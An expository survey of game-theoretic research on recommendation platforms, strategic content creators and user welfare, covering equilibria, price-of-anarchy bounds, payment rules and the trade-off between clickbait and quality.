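# Equilibria among competing engagement optimizers and strategic content producers

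## The basic model of platforms, creators and users

Recommendation platforms such as YouTube, TikTok, Instagram and X select a few items for each user from an enormous stock of videos, posts and articles. They compete with one another for people's time. The stock comes from creators, meaning anyone who makes content for a platform and chooses its topic, quality or quantity with rewards in mind. When a platform changes how it selects items, creators change what they make, which changes what the platform can select from. Economists and computer scientists study this loop as a game, a situation where each participant's best choice depends on what the others choose.

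Researchers disagree about how users fare once everyone has adapted. Some results suggest that competition among creators gives users nearly the best content possible, while others suggest that it fills feeds with content that gets clicks but offers users little. Competition between platforms may push them all toward more aggressive ranking, or it may restrain them because users can leave. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about how platforms rank content, how creators are paid and who moves first.

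### How a feed ranks content

X (2026) documents the ranking of its "For You" feed in some detail. The system first gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from the rest of the network. A neural network of the type behind chatbots then reads the user's history and estimates, for each post, the probability of fifteen different actions: that the user will like the post, reply to it, repost it, linger on it, block its author, and so on. The score of a post is a weighted sum of these probabilities,

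$$\text{score} = \sum_a w_a \, P(a),$$

where $a$ runs over the actions and $w_a$ is the weight of each. Likes, reposts and shares carry positive weights; blocks, mutes and reports carry negative ones. The system lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author, sorts what remains and shows the top $K$. The company had released an earlier formula under its old name, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* describes that release as the first by any major platform.

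The network scores each post independently of the other candidates, so a rival's post does not change a creator's predicted engagement. The rival's post can still reduce the creator's exposure, the number of times the platform shows the creator's content, because the feed has a limited number of places.

The formula uses only engagement, meaning user actions a platform can record, such as clicks, watch time, likes and comments. User welfare, the total benefit users get from what they see, is different, and platforms have to infer it. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's expert working group report, *Better Feeds*, warns that some platforms favour clicks and likes over stronger signals of long-term value. X's negative weights account for some of the difference between engagement and welfare, but watching a clip to the end still counts as engagement even if the user regrets it.

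Theorists replace the neural network with a simpler model. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz, 2023) represents users and items as points in an abstract space and measures a user's affinity for an item by how well the two points align. If the content never changes and the platform knows every affinity, the best policy is to give each user the item with the highest affinity, and the choice for one user has no bearing on any other. Other models make exposure probabilistic. In the *exposure games* of *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (2022), items with higher scores are more likely to be shown, and a "temperature" parameter sets how widely exposure spreads over the top-scoring items.

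### How creators earn

For ordinary videos, YouTube pays creators 55% of the net revenue from advertisements on their watch pages. For Shorts, its brief vertical videos, YouTube pools the feed's advertising revenue each month, sets part of it aside for music licences, divides the rest by each creator's share of "engaged views" in a country, and lets creators keep 45% of their allocation. In YouTube's example, a Short with 1 million of a country's 100 million engaged views is allocated £900 from a pool of £90,000, and its creator keeps £405. From 1 February 2027, creators will need at least 10 million qualifying views in 90 days to draw on the pool, which makes those who serve niche tastes less likely to earn anything from it. TikTok (2024) announced a reward formula for videos longer than a minute, based on originality, play duration, search value and audience engagement.

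Models usually reduce creators' reward schemes to one of two rules. Under pay by exposure, a creator earns a fixed amount each time the platform shows the item, regardless of how the user responds. Under pay by engagement, the reward rises with the user's response. *How Bad is Top-K Recommendation under Competing Content Creators?* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses the second rule and assumes that engagement equals the user's benefit. This assumption excludes gaming, which is effort that raises measured engagement without benefiting users.

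### The order of play

The standard game runs as follows.

1. The platform fixes a rule that decides which content each user sees.
2. Each creator chooses what to make.
3. Users arrive, see what the rule selects for them, and respond.
4. Creators collect their rewards, in views or in money, and reconsider. Play returns to step 2.

The platform moves first, so it ends up with the content its rule rewards, even if creators do not understand the rule. In *Content Prompting* (Prasad, Mladenov and Boutilier, 2023), creators hold rough beliefs about their own skill and about the audience each type of content would bring. They choose the content for which the product of skill and audience looks largest, see how it does, and correct their beliefs. They can settle on a poor choice because they have never tried a better one.

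### Equilibrium, user welfare and the price of anarchy

Let $s_i$ stand for the content that creator $i$ chooses, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_n)$ for the choices of all $n$ creators, and $s_{-i}$ for everyone's choices except $i$'s. Let $u_i(s)$ be the reward of creator $i$. The choices $s$ form an equilibrium if no creator gains by changing its own content alone:

$$u_i(s_i, s_{-i}) \ge u_i(s_i', s_{-i}) \quad \text{for every creator } i \text{ and every alternative } s_i'.$$

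This is a Nash equilibrium, and a pure one, because no creator randomizes. If user $j$ gets benefit $\pi_j(s)$, user welfare is the sum over all users, $W(s) = \sum_j \pi_j(s)$. The price of anarchy compares the best welfare that any choice of content could produce with the welfare at the worst equilibrium:

$$\text{PoA} = \frac{\max_s W(s)}{\min_{s \in E} W(s)},$$

where $E$ is the set of equilibria. A value of 1 means no loss, and a value of 2 means that users may end up with half of what they could have had. The numerator is what Boutilier and colleagues' "omnipotent" recommender would achieve, a fictional platform that can tell every creator what to make.

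Some games have no pure equilibrium, so Yao and colleagues use a broader concept, the coarse correlated equilibrium, to prove an upper bound on this ratio for platforms that show each user the $K$ best matches. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a pattern of joint choices, possibly random, from which no creator would gain on average by committing in advance to a single fixed choice. Creators settle into such patterns if they learn by trial and error and, in the long run, do no worse than their best fixed choice would have done. Every Nash equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium, so the bound holds for Nash equilibria too.

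### An example with sports and travel

Yao and colleagues motivate their model with a platform that has many sports fans and a few travel enthusiasts, where every creator may end up posting about sports. Suppose 80 users want only sports and 20 want only travel. Each user either sees content on their topic and gets a benefit of 1, or sees nothing and gets 0. Creators earn by the view, and those who choose the same topic split its audience equally. *PPA-Game* (2024) studies the same kind of contest with any number of creators and topics, using a proportional rule for dividing the audience.

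With two creators, both choose sports and get 40 views each. Neither gains by switching to travel, which would bring only 20. No other outcome is an equilibrium. If only one creator made travel content, it could double its views by switching to sports. If both did, each would get 10 views, and either could get all 80 sports fans by switching. User welfare at the equilibrium is 80, against a possible 100, so the price of anarchy is 1.25. The total loss seems modest, but it falls entirely on the 20 travel fans, who get no travel content.

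The outcome changes when there are more than four creators. If all $n$ of them make sports content, each gets $80/n$ views, which is less than the 20 that one of them could get by switching to travel.

| Creators | Views each if all choose sports | Views for one who moves to travel | Worst equilibrium | User welfare there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 20 | All on sports | 80 |
| 3 | 26.7 | 20 | All on sports | 80 |
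| 4 | 20 | 20 | All on sports (a tie) | 80 |
| 5 | 16 | 20 | Four on sports, one on travel | 100 |

With five creators, one moves to travel, each creator gets 20 views, and the price of anarchy falls to 1. With four, having three on sports and one on travel is also an equilibrium, and a good one, but the price of anarchy depends only on the worst equilibrium.

The threshold depends on what the platform shows users when nothing matches their interests. If it shows sports to travel fans when it has no travel content, those views count for the sports creators, who get $100/n$ each. Five creators can then all stay on sports without any of them gaining by switching to travel, but once there are six, any one of them would gain by switching. Showing sports to travel fans therefore weakens the incentive to make travel content.

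Users can lose even when everyone gets a recommendation from the start. Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz (2018), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Recommendation Systems with Strategic Content Providers*, give a case with three users and two creators. The first creator can make item A or item B; the second has only item C. Each user's satisfaction with each item is:

| | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
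| Item A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Item B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Item C | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The platform shows each user the most satisfying item available and pays the item's creator one unit per display. If the first creator makes item B, the platform shows it only to user 3, and the creator earns one unit. If the creator makes item A, the platform shows it to users 2 and 3, because it gives user 3 a satisfaction of 0.2 compared with 0.1 from the best alternative. The creator therefore makes A and earns two units, although total satisfaction is 2.0 with A and would have been 2.6 with B.

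A creator paid in proportion to satisfaction instead of displays would still choose A, because that choice would pay 1.1 rather than 0.9. The creator would collect the full 0.9 for user 2, even though item C would have given that user 0.8. Most of the reward would therefore be for taking an audience from a rival, and very little for making anyone better off.

### From shops on a street to recommended feeds

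The idea that competitors crowd toward the middle is an old one in economics. Hotelling (1929), in *Stability in Competition*, imagined two shops on a street with customers spread evenly along it, each of whom buys wherever the price plus the cost of transport is lower. Customers would travel least if the shops were at the quarter points. But Hotelling argued that if one shop stays put, the other earns most by opening right beside it, on the side with more customers. Distance can also represent differences in taste, so two cider merchants choosing how sweet to make their cider have the same incentive to be alike, which leads to what Hotelling called "excessive sameness". The paper extends the point to political parties and churches.

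*On Hotelling's "Stability in Competition"* (d'Aspremont, Gabszewicz and Thisse, 1979) exposed a flaw in the argument fifty years later. When the shops stand close together, each can take the whole market by slightly undercutting the other, so no equilibrium in prices exists. If transport costs instead grow with the square of the distance, an equilibrium in prices always exists, and each shop does best by moving as far from the other as it can. Sellers still cluster in the version without prices, where they only try to attract as many customers as possible. That version suits a free feed, where creators don't charge viewers. Hotelling also saw that sellers have less reason to cluster when distant customers buy less, and the same should hold for creators when users close the app because nothing suits them.

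*From Recommendation Systems to Facility Location Games* (Ben-Porat, Goren and colleagues, 2018) applies the price-free version to a recommender. Two blogs each choose a mix of news and articles, represented by a point between 0 and 1, and the platform sends each reader to the nearer blog. Both blogs choose the middle, so the average distance between what readers want and what they get is 1/4. This is twice the minimum of 1/8, which readers would get with the blogs at 1/4 and 3/4. With three blogs, no pure equilibrium exists. For larger even numbers of blogs, the average distance in the worst equilibrium is still twice the minimum, while in the best equilibrium it approaches the minimum as the number of blogs grows. The theory does not determine which of these outcomes creators would reach.

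Work on search engines came between the work on shops and the work on blogs. Ben-Porat and colleagues trace their approach to a model in which authors write documents to rank highly in search results, and showing every searcher the most relevant document can lead to worse documents. Games specifically about recommender systems began in the late 2010s with papers such as those of Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz. Later models let content vary along many dimensions. By 2024 the field had grown large enough for an overview, *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (2024), to treat creators' competition for recommendations as a separate line of research.

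### Three comparisons behind the word "worse"

Whether an outcome is worse for users depends on the baseline, and the literature uses more than one. Let $W(\text{fixed}, 1)$ be user welfare when one platform ranks content that never changes, and let $W(\text{adapt}, 1)$ be user welfare when creators respond to that platform. Let $W(\text{fixed}, m)$ and $W(\text{adapt}, m)$ be the same quantities with $m$ rival platforms.

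Comparing $W(\text{adapt}, 1)$ with $W(\text{fixed}, 1)$ shows how creators' adaptation affects user welfare when there is a single platform. The effect depends on the initial content. In the sports and travel example with two creators, adaptation lowers user welfare from 100 to 80 if the creators start with one topic each, but raises it from 20 to 80 if both start with travel. The price of anarchy avoids this dependence by using the best possible content as its baseline, so a high value does not show that users were better off before creators adapted.

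Another comparison is between a single platform and several competing ones, with creators treated the same way in both cases. With several platforms, each one considers its rivals when choosing its rules, and users can switch between them.

Making both changes together gives the third comparison, $W(\text{adapt}, m)$ against $W(\text{fixed}, 1)$. It splits into two steps:

$$\big[W(\text{adapt}, 1) - W(\text{fixed}, 1)\big] + \big[W(\text{adapt}, m) - W(\text{adapt}, 1)\big].$$

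The second bracket is the effect of rivalry when creators respond to it. A study of rival platforms with fixed content instead measures $W(\text{fixed}, m) - W(\text{fixed}, 1)$. The two effects can even have opposite signs, because creators may choose differently when they face several platforms or post on all of them. Adding a result about creators on one platform to a result about rival platforms with fixed content therefore does not give the combined effect.

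Each theorem or field study covers only one of these comparisons. For example, Yao and colleagues prove a bound for creators who adapt to a single platform. Adding a second platform could raise or lower user welfare without contradicting that bound.

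## The view that competition among creators serves users well

The optimistic view is that crowding pushes creators toward neglected topics. Every creator who joins a popular topic leaves a smaller share of the audience for the others, until a neglected topic offers a larger audience. In the sports and travel example, this happened when a fifth creator arrived. Several theorems suggest that the same pressure gives users a large part of the benefit they could have had, even when tastes are mixed and creators know little about the game they are playing.

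### Creators in proportion to audiences

A general version of the example comes from Acharya, Vangala and colleagues (2024), in *Producers Equilibria and Dynamics in Engagement-Driven Recommender Systems*. Each user cares about one topic, the platform shows items with probabilities proportional to how well they match the user, and creators earn by engagement. Let $m_f$ be the number of users who want topic $f$, and $n_f$ the number of creators who make it. A division of creators among topics is an equilibrium exactly when

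$$\frac{n_f}{m_f} \le \frac{n_g + 1}{m_g} \quad \text{for all topics } f \text{ and } g.$$

The left side measures how crowded topic $f$ is now, and the right side measures how crowded topic $g$ would be if one more creator joined it. If the inequality fails, a creator on $f$ gains by moving to $g$. The number of creators on each topic is therefore proportional to the number of users who want it, apart from rounding. With 80 sports fans, 20 travel fans and ten creators, eight creators make sports content and two make travel content.

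Small groups can go unserved because a topic needs enough fans to support one whole creator. If one user in a thousand wants travel and the rest want sports, every creator can stay on sports until the platform has about a thousand creators. A platform with millions of creators passes that threshold, but the creators working in a minority language may be too few.

Acharya and colleagues let each creator divide its effort among many "features", the dimensions of taste that a recommendation algorithm extracts from data. They prove that at equilibrium every creator puts all its effort into one feature rather than hedging by mixing several. A closer match helps a creator in two ways, since the platform shows the item more often and users engage more when they see it. Under the proportional rule, a creator whose content matches a user to degree $x$, against rivals whose matches add up to $S$, earns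 $x^2/(x+S)$ from that user. This curve gets steeper as $x$ rises, so a creator earns more by concentrating its effort than by spreading it. The proof assumes that every user has at least a slight interest in every feature.

### A limit on the total loss

Yao and colleagues drop the assumption that users fall into neat groups. The relevance of item $s_i$ to user $j$ is a number $\sigma_{ij}$ between 0 and 1, which the platform knows. The platform shows the user the $K$ most relevant items, and the user picks the one with the highest value of $\sigma_{ij} + \varepsilon_i$. The random term $\varepsilon_i$ stands for anything the platform could not predict, such as the user's mood. It has mean zero and follows a Gumbel distribution, a slightly lopsided bell curve, whose spread depends on a parameter $\beta$. The probability that the user picks item $i$ from the list, and the user's average benefit,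 are then

$$\Pr(j \to i) = \frac{e^{\sigma_{ij}/\beta}}{\sum_k e^{\sigma_{kj}/\beta}}, \qquad \pi_j = \beta \log \sum_k e^{\sigma_{kj}/\beta},$$

where $k$ runs over the items in the list. At $\beta = 0.1$, a user is about 22,000 times as likely to pick a perfectly relevant item as an irrelevant one. At $\beta = 0.5$, the factor is only about seven.

Each creator's reward is the total benefit of the users who pick its content, so the rewards of all creators add up to user welfare. Creators' choices lead to the coarse correlated equilibria described earlier if the creators are "no-regret" learners, meaning that their average shortfall against their best fixed choice (their regret) shrinks to zero over time. They can achieve this with standard learning algorithms, without knowing the formulas or what their rivals are doing, even if they see only the reward for the content they made.

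For every such equilibrium, Yao and colleagues prove that

$$\text{PoA} < 1 + \frac{1}{c}, \qquad c = \frac{a \log M}{M \log (M/K)}, \qquad \text{where } a = e^{1/\beta} \text{ and } M = a + K - 1.$$

The value of $c$ is never below 1, so competition never costs users more than half of the best possible welfare. The bound gets better as the list grows or as users' choices become more random:

| Items shown ($K$) | Bound at $\beta = 0.1$ | Bound at $\beta = 0.5$ |
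|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 1.89 | 1.65 |
| 5 | 1.84 | 1.52 |
| 20 | 1.70 | 1.30 |
| 100 | 1.54 | 1.19 |

The improvement is slow, because the excess over 1 shrinks in proportion to $1/\log K$. The bound cannot be tightened much, because for small $\beta$ and lists that are not too long, the same paper constructs games with $n$ creators in which the price of anarchy exceeds $\frac{n-1}{n} + \frac{1}{1 + 5\beta \log K}$.

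The proof compares what creators earn with what they add. Let $W(s_{-i})$ be user welfare if creator $i$ left the platform. The first step shows that

$$u_i(s) \ge c\,[W(s) - W(s_{-i})],$$

so a creator earns at least $c$ times what users would lose by the departure. The second step shows that content has diminishing returns: a new item adds less to a well-stocked platform than to a sparse one.

Now let $s$ be an equilibrium and $s^*$ the best possible set of choices. Each creator could switch to its part of $s^*$, and would then earn at least $c$ times what that item adds to everyone else's content. At equilibrium no such switch pays, so the creators' current rewards, which add up to $W(s)$, are at least as large as the sum of what they would earn by switching one at a time. Because of diminishing returns, the items in $s^*$ together add at least $W(s^*) - W(s)$. Therefore

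$$W(s) \ge c\,[W(s^*) - W(s)], \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \frac{W(s^*)}{W(s)} \le 1 + \frac{1}{c}.$$

The argument only requires that no creator can profit by switching to one fixed choice, which is true in any coarse correlated equilibrium. If creators are still learning, the bound has an extra term proportional to their average regret, which shrinks over time.

Some of the improvement with longer lists has nothing to do with creators. By the formula for $\pi_j$, a user who sees $K$ irrelevant items still gets an average benefit of $\beta \log K$ from picking whichever one suits the moment. With $K$ perfect items the benefit is $1 + \beta \log K$. The ratio of the second benefit to the first approaches 1 as $K$ grows, so very long lists would look efficient even if every creator made irrelevant content. With $\beta = 0.5$ and $K = 100$, perfect items would give users at most about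 1.43 times the benefit of whatever creators actually made. The bounds for short lists are therefore better evidence that competition works.

In simulations, users usually fare better than in the worst case. Yao and colleagues used MovieLens film ratings to model 6,040 users, and let each simulated creator choose among 500 films. With lists of five, $\beta = 0.1$ and five creators, the best achievable welfare was 1.10 times the average welfare over 1,000 rounds. With 100 creators, the ratio was 1.02. These ratios may be slightly too low, because the search for the best achievable welfare was approximate. Creators still made more drama, the most popular genre, than was ideal for users, but their output became more varied as their number grew.

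Learning matters most when there are few creators. The ratio was 1.10 when creators tried something at random in 10% of rounds, but 1.51 when they did so in only 0.3%. The structure of the audience also affects the ratio. In an artificial test where half of the users wanted the same thing and the platform showed each user one item, the ratio reached 1.72 with five creators.

### Pay by engagement and pay by the view

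The guarantee no longer holds if creators earn a fixed amount per view. Suppose 100 casual viewers each get a benefit of 0.05 from general-interest videos, 10 enthusiasts each get a benefit of 1 from specialist videos, and neither group benefits from the other kind. The platform shows each viewer the single best match available. One creator can make only general videos, and the other can make either kind.

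If the second creator makes general videos, the two creators split all 110 views and get 55 each. A specialist video would get only 10 views. Under pay by exposure, the second creator therefore makes general videos, and user welfare is $100 \times 0.05 = 5$. Under pay by engagement, a general video earns 2.5 and a specialist one earns 10, so the second creator serves the enthusiasts and welfare rises to 15. The price of anarchy is 3 under pay by exposure and 1 under pay by engagement. If casual viewers get only 0.01 from general videos, the price of anarchy under pay by exposure is 11.

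Yao and colleagues use a construction of this kind to prove that the price of anarchy under pay by exposure can exceed 2 for any list length when users' choices are predictable enough, and that it has no upper limit when the platform shows only one item. In their simulations, the difference between the two payment rules was largest when creators could easily make bland content that everyone tolerated, and it shrank as lists grew longer or users' choices became more random.

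Actual payment schemes fall between the two rules. YouTube's "engaged views" for Shorts filter out some indifferent viewers but count a clip that a viewer mildly enjoys the same as one they love. TikTok's formula, which includes play duration, is closer to pay by engagement.

Paying creators by engagement does not remove the loss entirely. In the earlier example with items A, B and C, the price of anarchy is 1.3 under either payment rule, well below the bound of 2.

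### When broad appeal becomes too expensive

In the models discussed so far, creators choose what to make at no cost. Real creators also decide how much to spend on quality, and they may try to please everyone with a single expensive product. *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022) examines when that strategy stops being profitable.

The model represents each user by a vector $u$ and each item by a vector $p$, both with no negative coordinates. The value of the item to the user is the inner product $\langle u, p \rangle$, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The direction of $p$ is the item's genre and its length $\|p\|$ is its quality. The platform shows each user the item with the highest value. A creator's profit is the number of users who see its item minus a one-time production cost of $\|p\|^\gamma$, with $\gamma \ge 1$. Because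 creators are paid by exposure, any specialization in the model arises without pay by engagement.

In a simple example, one user at $(1,0)$ cares only about comedy and another at $(0,1)$ cares only about drama. An item at $(1,0)$ gives the comedy fan a value of 1 and costs 1. A single item that gives both users a value of 1 must be at $(1,1)$, which has length $\sqrt{2}$ and costs $2^{\gamma/2}$. At $\gamma = 1$ this item costs about 1.41, less than the total of 2 for two separate items. The costs are equal at $\gamma = 2$, and at $\gamma = 4$ the combined item costs 4, twice as much as separate items.

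The exact condition for specialization follows the same logic. For two equally large groups of users whose vectors stand at an angle $\theta$, and cost based on ordinary Euclidean length, all creators make the same genre when $\gamma$ is below

$$\gamma^* = \frac{2}{1 - \cos\theta},$$

and they specialize when $\gamma$ is above it. The threshold is 2 for users with nothing in common ($\theta = 90°$), 4 at 60° and about 15 at 30°. The more similar the users are, the steeper costs must be before creators stop aiming at both groups.

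The test for any number of users considers all items of length 1. Each item has a list of values, one per user, with every value raised to the power $\gamma$. An equilibrium with a single genre exists exactly when no weighted average of these lists has a larger product across users than the best single list. This condition doesn't depend on the number of creators. Jagadeesan and colleagues also estimated the threshold from MovieLens ratings and found that it generally fell as the algorithm described tastes with more features, so a more detailed picture of users encourages specialization.

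Creators in this model never settle on fixed content. If two of them tie, either can win by raising quality slightly, and a creator who wins clearly can save money by lowering it. At equilibrium they randomize, and specialization means that their random choices cover more than one genre. With the comedy fan, the drama fan, two creators and $\gamma \ge 2$, there is an equilibrium in which both creators choose points on a quarter circle of radius $r = (2/\gamma)^{1/\gamma}$. They randomize so that an item at $(x, y)$ beats the rival's item for the comedy fan with probability $x^2/r^2$ and for the drama fan with probability $y^2/r^2$. The expected profit of an item of length $q$, up to the radius $r$, is therefore

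$$\frac{x^2 + y^2}{r^2} - q^\gamma = \frac{q^2}{r^2} - q^\gamma,$$

which depends on quality alone and is largest at $q = r$. Each creator wins one user on average, spends $2/\gamma$ and keeps $1 - 2/\gamma$.

At $\gamma = 4$, quality (the radius) is 0.84 and each creator keeps half of its revenue as profit. Quality would have been 1 if competition had forced both creators to spend everything they earned. Competition pushes profits to zero when all creators make the same genre. Specialization weakens the pressure to improve quality because rivals are often targeting different users.

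Users also lose value because creators can't coordinate. On average, the better of the two items gives each user a value of $0.8r$. If the creators spent the same amount but agreed to serve one user each, every user would get $r$. Jagadeesan and colleagues leave open whether specialization helps users overall, since users gain variety but may lose quality. The loss of competitive pressure shrinks in a large market. Total revenue cannot exceed the number of users, so profit per creator falls toward zero as more creators enter.

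### Markets that never settle

A standard objection to these models is that creators may never reach an equilibrium in which each makes something definite. Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz prove this with two creators, three users and three possible items. With one choice of numbers, the users' satisfaction is:

| | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Item 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
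| Item 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

If the platform always shows the more satisfying item, item 2 wins two of the three users against item 1, item 3 wins two against item 2, and item 1 wins two against item 3. As in rock, paper, scissors, the creator who is behind can always do better by switching items, so no pure equilibrium exists.

The theorem extends beyond ranking by relevance to any rule that always shows something and meets four fairness conditions: it never shows a user items of no value to them, it gives equally satisfying items equal chances, it gives the best item a higher chance than the rest, and its treatment of one user does not depend on which other users are present. No such rule guarantees a pure equilibrium in every game.

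Defenders of this view reply that users don't necessarily need an equilibrium. In the table above, any two different items give the three users a total satisfaction of 2.5, the maximum. If the creators take turns making their best response, they move around the cycle without ever making the same item, so welfare stays at 2.5. The bound for learning creators is more general, since it applies to average welfare whether or not their choices ever settle. But it requires that creators be paid by engagement, and it is little help in judging the harm that instability itself might cause, such as creators giving up because their income is unpredictable.

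Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz prefer to restore stability by changing the ranking. Their "Shapley mediator" is named after the Shapley value, a formula for dividing a joint payoff according to what each participant adds. For each user, the platform draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks at random among the items that would give the user at least that much satisfaction. If no item qualifies, it shows nothing. Under this rule, creators who keep switching to better choices always reach a pure equilibrium. It is also the only rule that meets the fairness conditions, guarantees stability, and shows an item with a probability equal to the user's highest available satisfaction.

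In the earlier example with items A, B and C, the mediator gives the first creator 1.6 expected displays for B and only 0.7 for A. The creator switches to B, and user welfare rises from 2.0 to 2.145. It would be 2.6 if the platform then showed everyone their best match, but the mediator sometimes shows a worse item or nothing. The loss can be much greater in other games, so stability alone does little to protect users. If users get nothing from an empty slot, the price of anarchy for users has no upper limit under the mediator, and also none under ranking by relevance when creators earn per display.

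A later proposal keeps the usual ranking but has the platform add documents of its own. Nachimovsky and Tennenholtz (2025), in *On the Power of Strategic Corpus Enrichment in Content Creation Games*, study publishers who each divide one document among several topics and want to rank first on as many as possible. Suppose two publishers cover four topics, each splitting its document evenly between two of them. Either could win one of the rival's topics by giving it slightly more than half of its document, and still win its own two with less than a quarter each, because the rival doesn't cover them. The platform can prevent this by adding fixed documents that cover every topic at slightly more than a quarter, since a publisher who did this would then rank below them on its original topics. The number of fixed documents needed never exceeds the number of publishers, and the resulting equilibrium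 gives the worst-covered topic the best coverage possible.

### Randomness in the ranking

Small technical choices can determine whether creators make different kinds of content. *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* studies exposure games, in which every item is a vector of length 1 and creators earn by exposure. It proves that when the temperature $\tau$ is high, which spreads exposure widely, it is very nearly an equilibrium for all creators to make the same content, aimed at the average user. When $\tau$ is low, creators seek and defend niches, sometimes by placing their content between a group of users and the nearest rival. For the same audience, there can be zero, one, several or infinitely many approximate equilibria, depending on $\tau$.

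Platforms often add randomness to learn what users like and to give unfamiliar content a chance. Too much randomness discourages niche content, because if the platform shows items almost at random, content made for a small group mostly reaches other people, and its creator has little reason to make it. In numerical experiments with MovieLens and listening data from the music service LastFM, creators had already bunched together at $\tau = 1$.

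With two creators, two features and no negative coordinates, a platform that always shows the best match always has a pure equilibrium, as in Hotelling's model. With a third feature or negative coordinates, there may be no pure equilibrium. The number of features also affects who benefits. In the MovieLens experiments, where 71% of the users were men, raising the number of features from 3 to 50 shifted creators' incentives towards content more favourable to men.

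Acharya and colleagues found the same effect of temperature when creators earn by engagement. At $\tau = 100$ all the simulated creators targeted the most popular feature, and as the temperature fell to 0.01 they spread out and user welfare rose. But at the greedy extreme, where the platform showed only the best match, a search in which creators took turns improving their choices reached a pure equilibrium in only 269 of 360 runs, compared with all 360 at temperatures of 0.1 or more.

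These results seem to conflict with the top-$K$ bound, which improves with randomness. Both models use the same exponential formula, but in the model of Yao and colleagues the randomness comes from users, who pick the item that suits them at that moment, and the extra benefit from that fit counts toward their welfare. In these experiments, the platform's selection is random, so it sometimes shows people content that suits them less. A platform can therefore offer users several good matches to choose from without making its own selection more random.

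### The assumptions behind the optimistic result

The most important assumption is that creators' rewards add up to user welfare. The proof of the top-$K$ bound uses this equality to replace the sum of rewards at equilibrium with $W(s)$. If creators can game engagement, for example with clickbait, that step fails. Yao and colleagues leave open what happens when rewards and benefits are correlated but not equal, and whether the result holds for other kinds of randomness in users' choices or for users who pick several items from a list.

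This view also assumes that the platform can identify what is relevant to each user. *Lower Bias, Higher Welfare* (2025) relaxes this assumption. In its model, users' benefits depend on their true tastes, but the platform ranks content by noisy estimates of those tastes, so creators compete to satisfy the estimates. The estimates will probably be least accurate for people with unusual tastes or short histories, who depend most on specialization.

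The models also give creators a good deal of control. Both Acharya and colleagues and the paper on exposure games assume that creators can place their content exactly where they want it among the algorithm's features, and both acknowledge that real creators can only guess how an edit will move it. No-regret learning requires less knowledge but takes time. If audiences or ranking rules change faster than creators can learn, the bound keeps its extra regret term.

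The bound also takes the set of creators and their abilities as given. If nobody on the platform can make good travel videos, the lack of such videos does not count as a loss, because even the best possible arrangement of those creators would not provide them. The calculation also excludes entry and production costs.

Finally, the bound applies to total welfare, which can be high even when some users get nothing, like the travel fans on a platform with only two creators. More creators would fix that case, but the bound alone doesn't guarantee anything for a particular group.

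## The view that rewarding engagement lowers the quality of content

The limit on users' losses in the top-$K$ model holds only if engagement measures what users get out of content. Even with only one platform, creators who can raise engagement by other means, such as sensational headlines or provocation, may put their effort into those, and users can then end up worse off than if the platform had picked items at random. A single platform can also discourage effort by being slow to reward it, and its content can become less varied as creators and audiences adapt to each other.

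### Why quality and gaming rise together

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, let each creator choose an amount of quality, $q$, and an amount of gaming, $g$. Both raise engagement, but quality makes users better off and gaming makes them worse off. In the simplest version of the model,

$$\text{engagement} = q + g, \qquad \text{benefit} = q - \frac{g}{t} + b, \qquad \text{cost} = q + \lambda g.$$

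Here $b$ is the benefit of content made with no effort, $t$ is the user's tolerance for gaming, and $\lambda$ is the cost of a unit of gaming when a unit of quality costs 1. The model assumes that $\lambda$ is less than 1. For example, adding a sensational phrase takes much less time than checking facts.

Users ignore any item that would give them a negative benefit. The platform shows each user the remaining item with the highest engagement. A creator's revenue is the share of users who see its item, and the creator pays the production cost even if no one sees it.

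Creators use gaming first because it raises engagement with less effort than quality does. They can add more until the user is about to leave. After that, a creator who wants more engagement must also add quality to offset the extra gaming. The most engaging items therefore have the most of both, as when a good article has a clickbait headline. Immorlica and colleagues prove that if all users have the same tolerance for gaming and gaming takes some effort, an item with more gaming never has lower quality at equilibrium.

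They looked for this pattern in survey data from 1,730 Twitter users, who had rated how angry each tweet's author seemed in a sample from their feeds. Angrier tweets had slightly more likes, with a rank correlation of 0.13 in the engagement-based feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. For non-political tweets in the chronological feed, the correlation was almost zero. This only weakly supports the theory, because the test uses likes to measure quality, and likes are a form of engagement that anger can attract.

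### A case with two creators

Suppose $b = 1$ and $t = 1$, so an effortless post gives the user a benefit of 1 and a unit of gaming cancels a unit of quality. There are two creators, and gaming is free.

Each creator adds one unit of gaming at no cost, which reduces the user's benefit to zero. Every further unit of gaming requires a unit of quality. An item of quality $q$ therefore has gaming of $1 + q$ and engagement of $1 + 2q$, and the creator with the higher quality wins the user.

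As in the comedy and drama example, no fixed choice is stable, so both creators randomize. At equilibrium every quality between 0 and 1 is equally likely. An item of quality $q$ then wins with probability $q$ and costs $q$, so every choice breaks even. Neither creator chooses a quality above 1, because it would cost more than the whole audience is worth.

The user sees the better of the two items, and its quality is 2/3 on average. But the user's benefit is always $q - (1 + q) + 1 = 0$.

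Under random recommendations, creators gain nothing from effort of either kind. They post effortless content, and the user gets a benefit of 1. If the platform could observe quality and rank by it alone, creators would compete on quality just as hard as before but without any gaming, and the average benefit would be 1.67. The same calculation for other costs of gaming gives:

| Ranking rule | Average gaming | Average quality | Average benefit |
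|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement, gaming free | 1.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Engagement, $\lambda = 0.25$ | 1.32 | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Engagement, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 1.06 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Random | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Quality | 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 |

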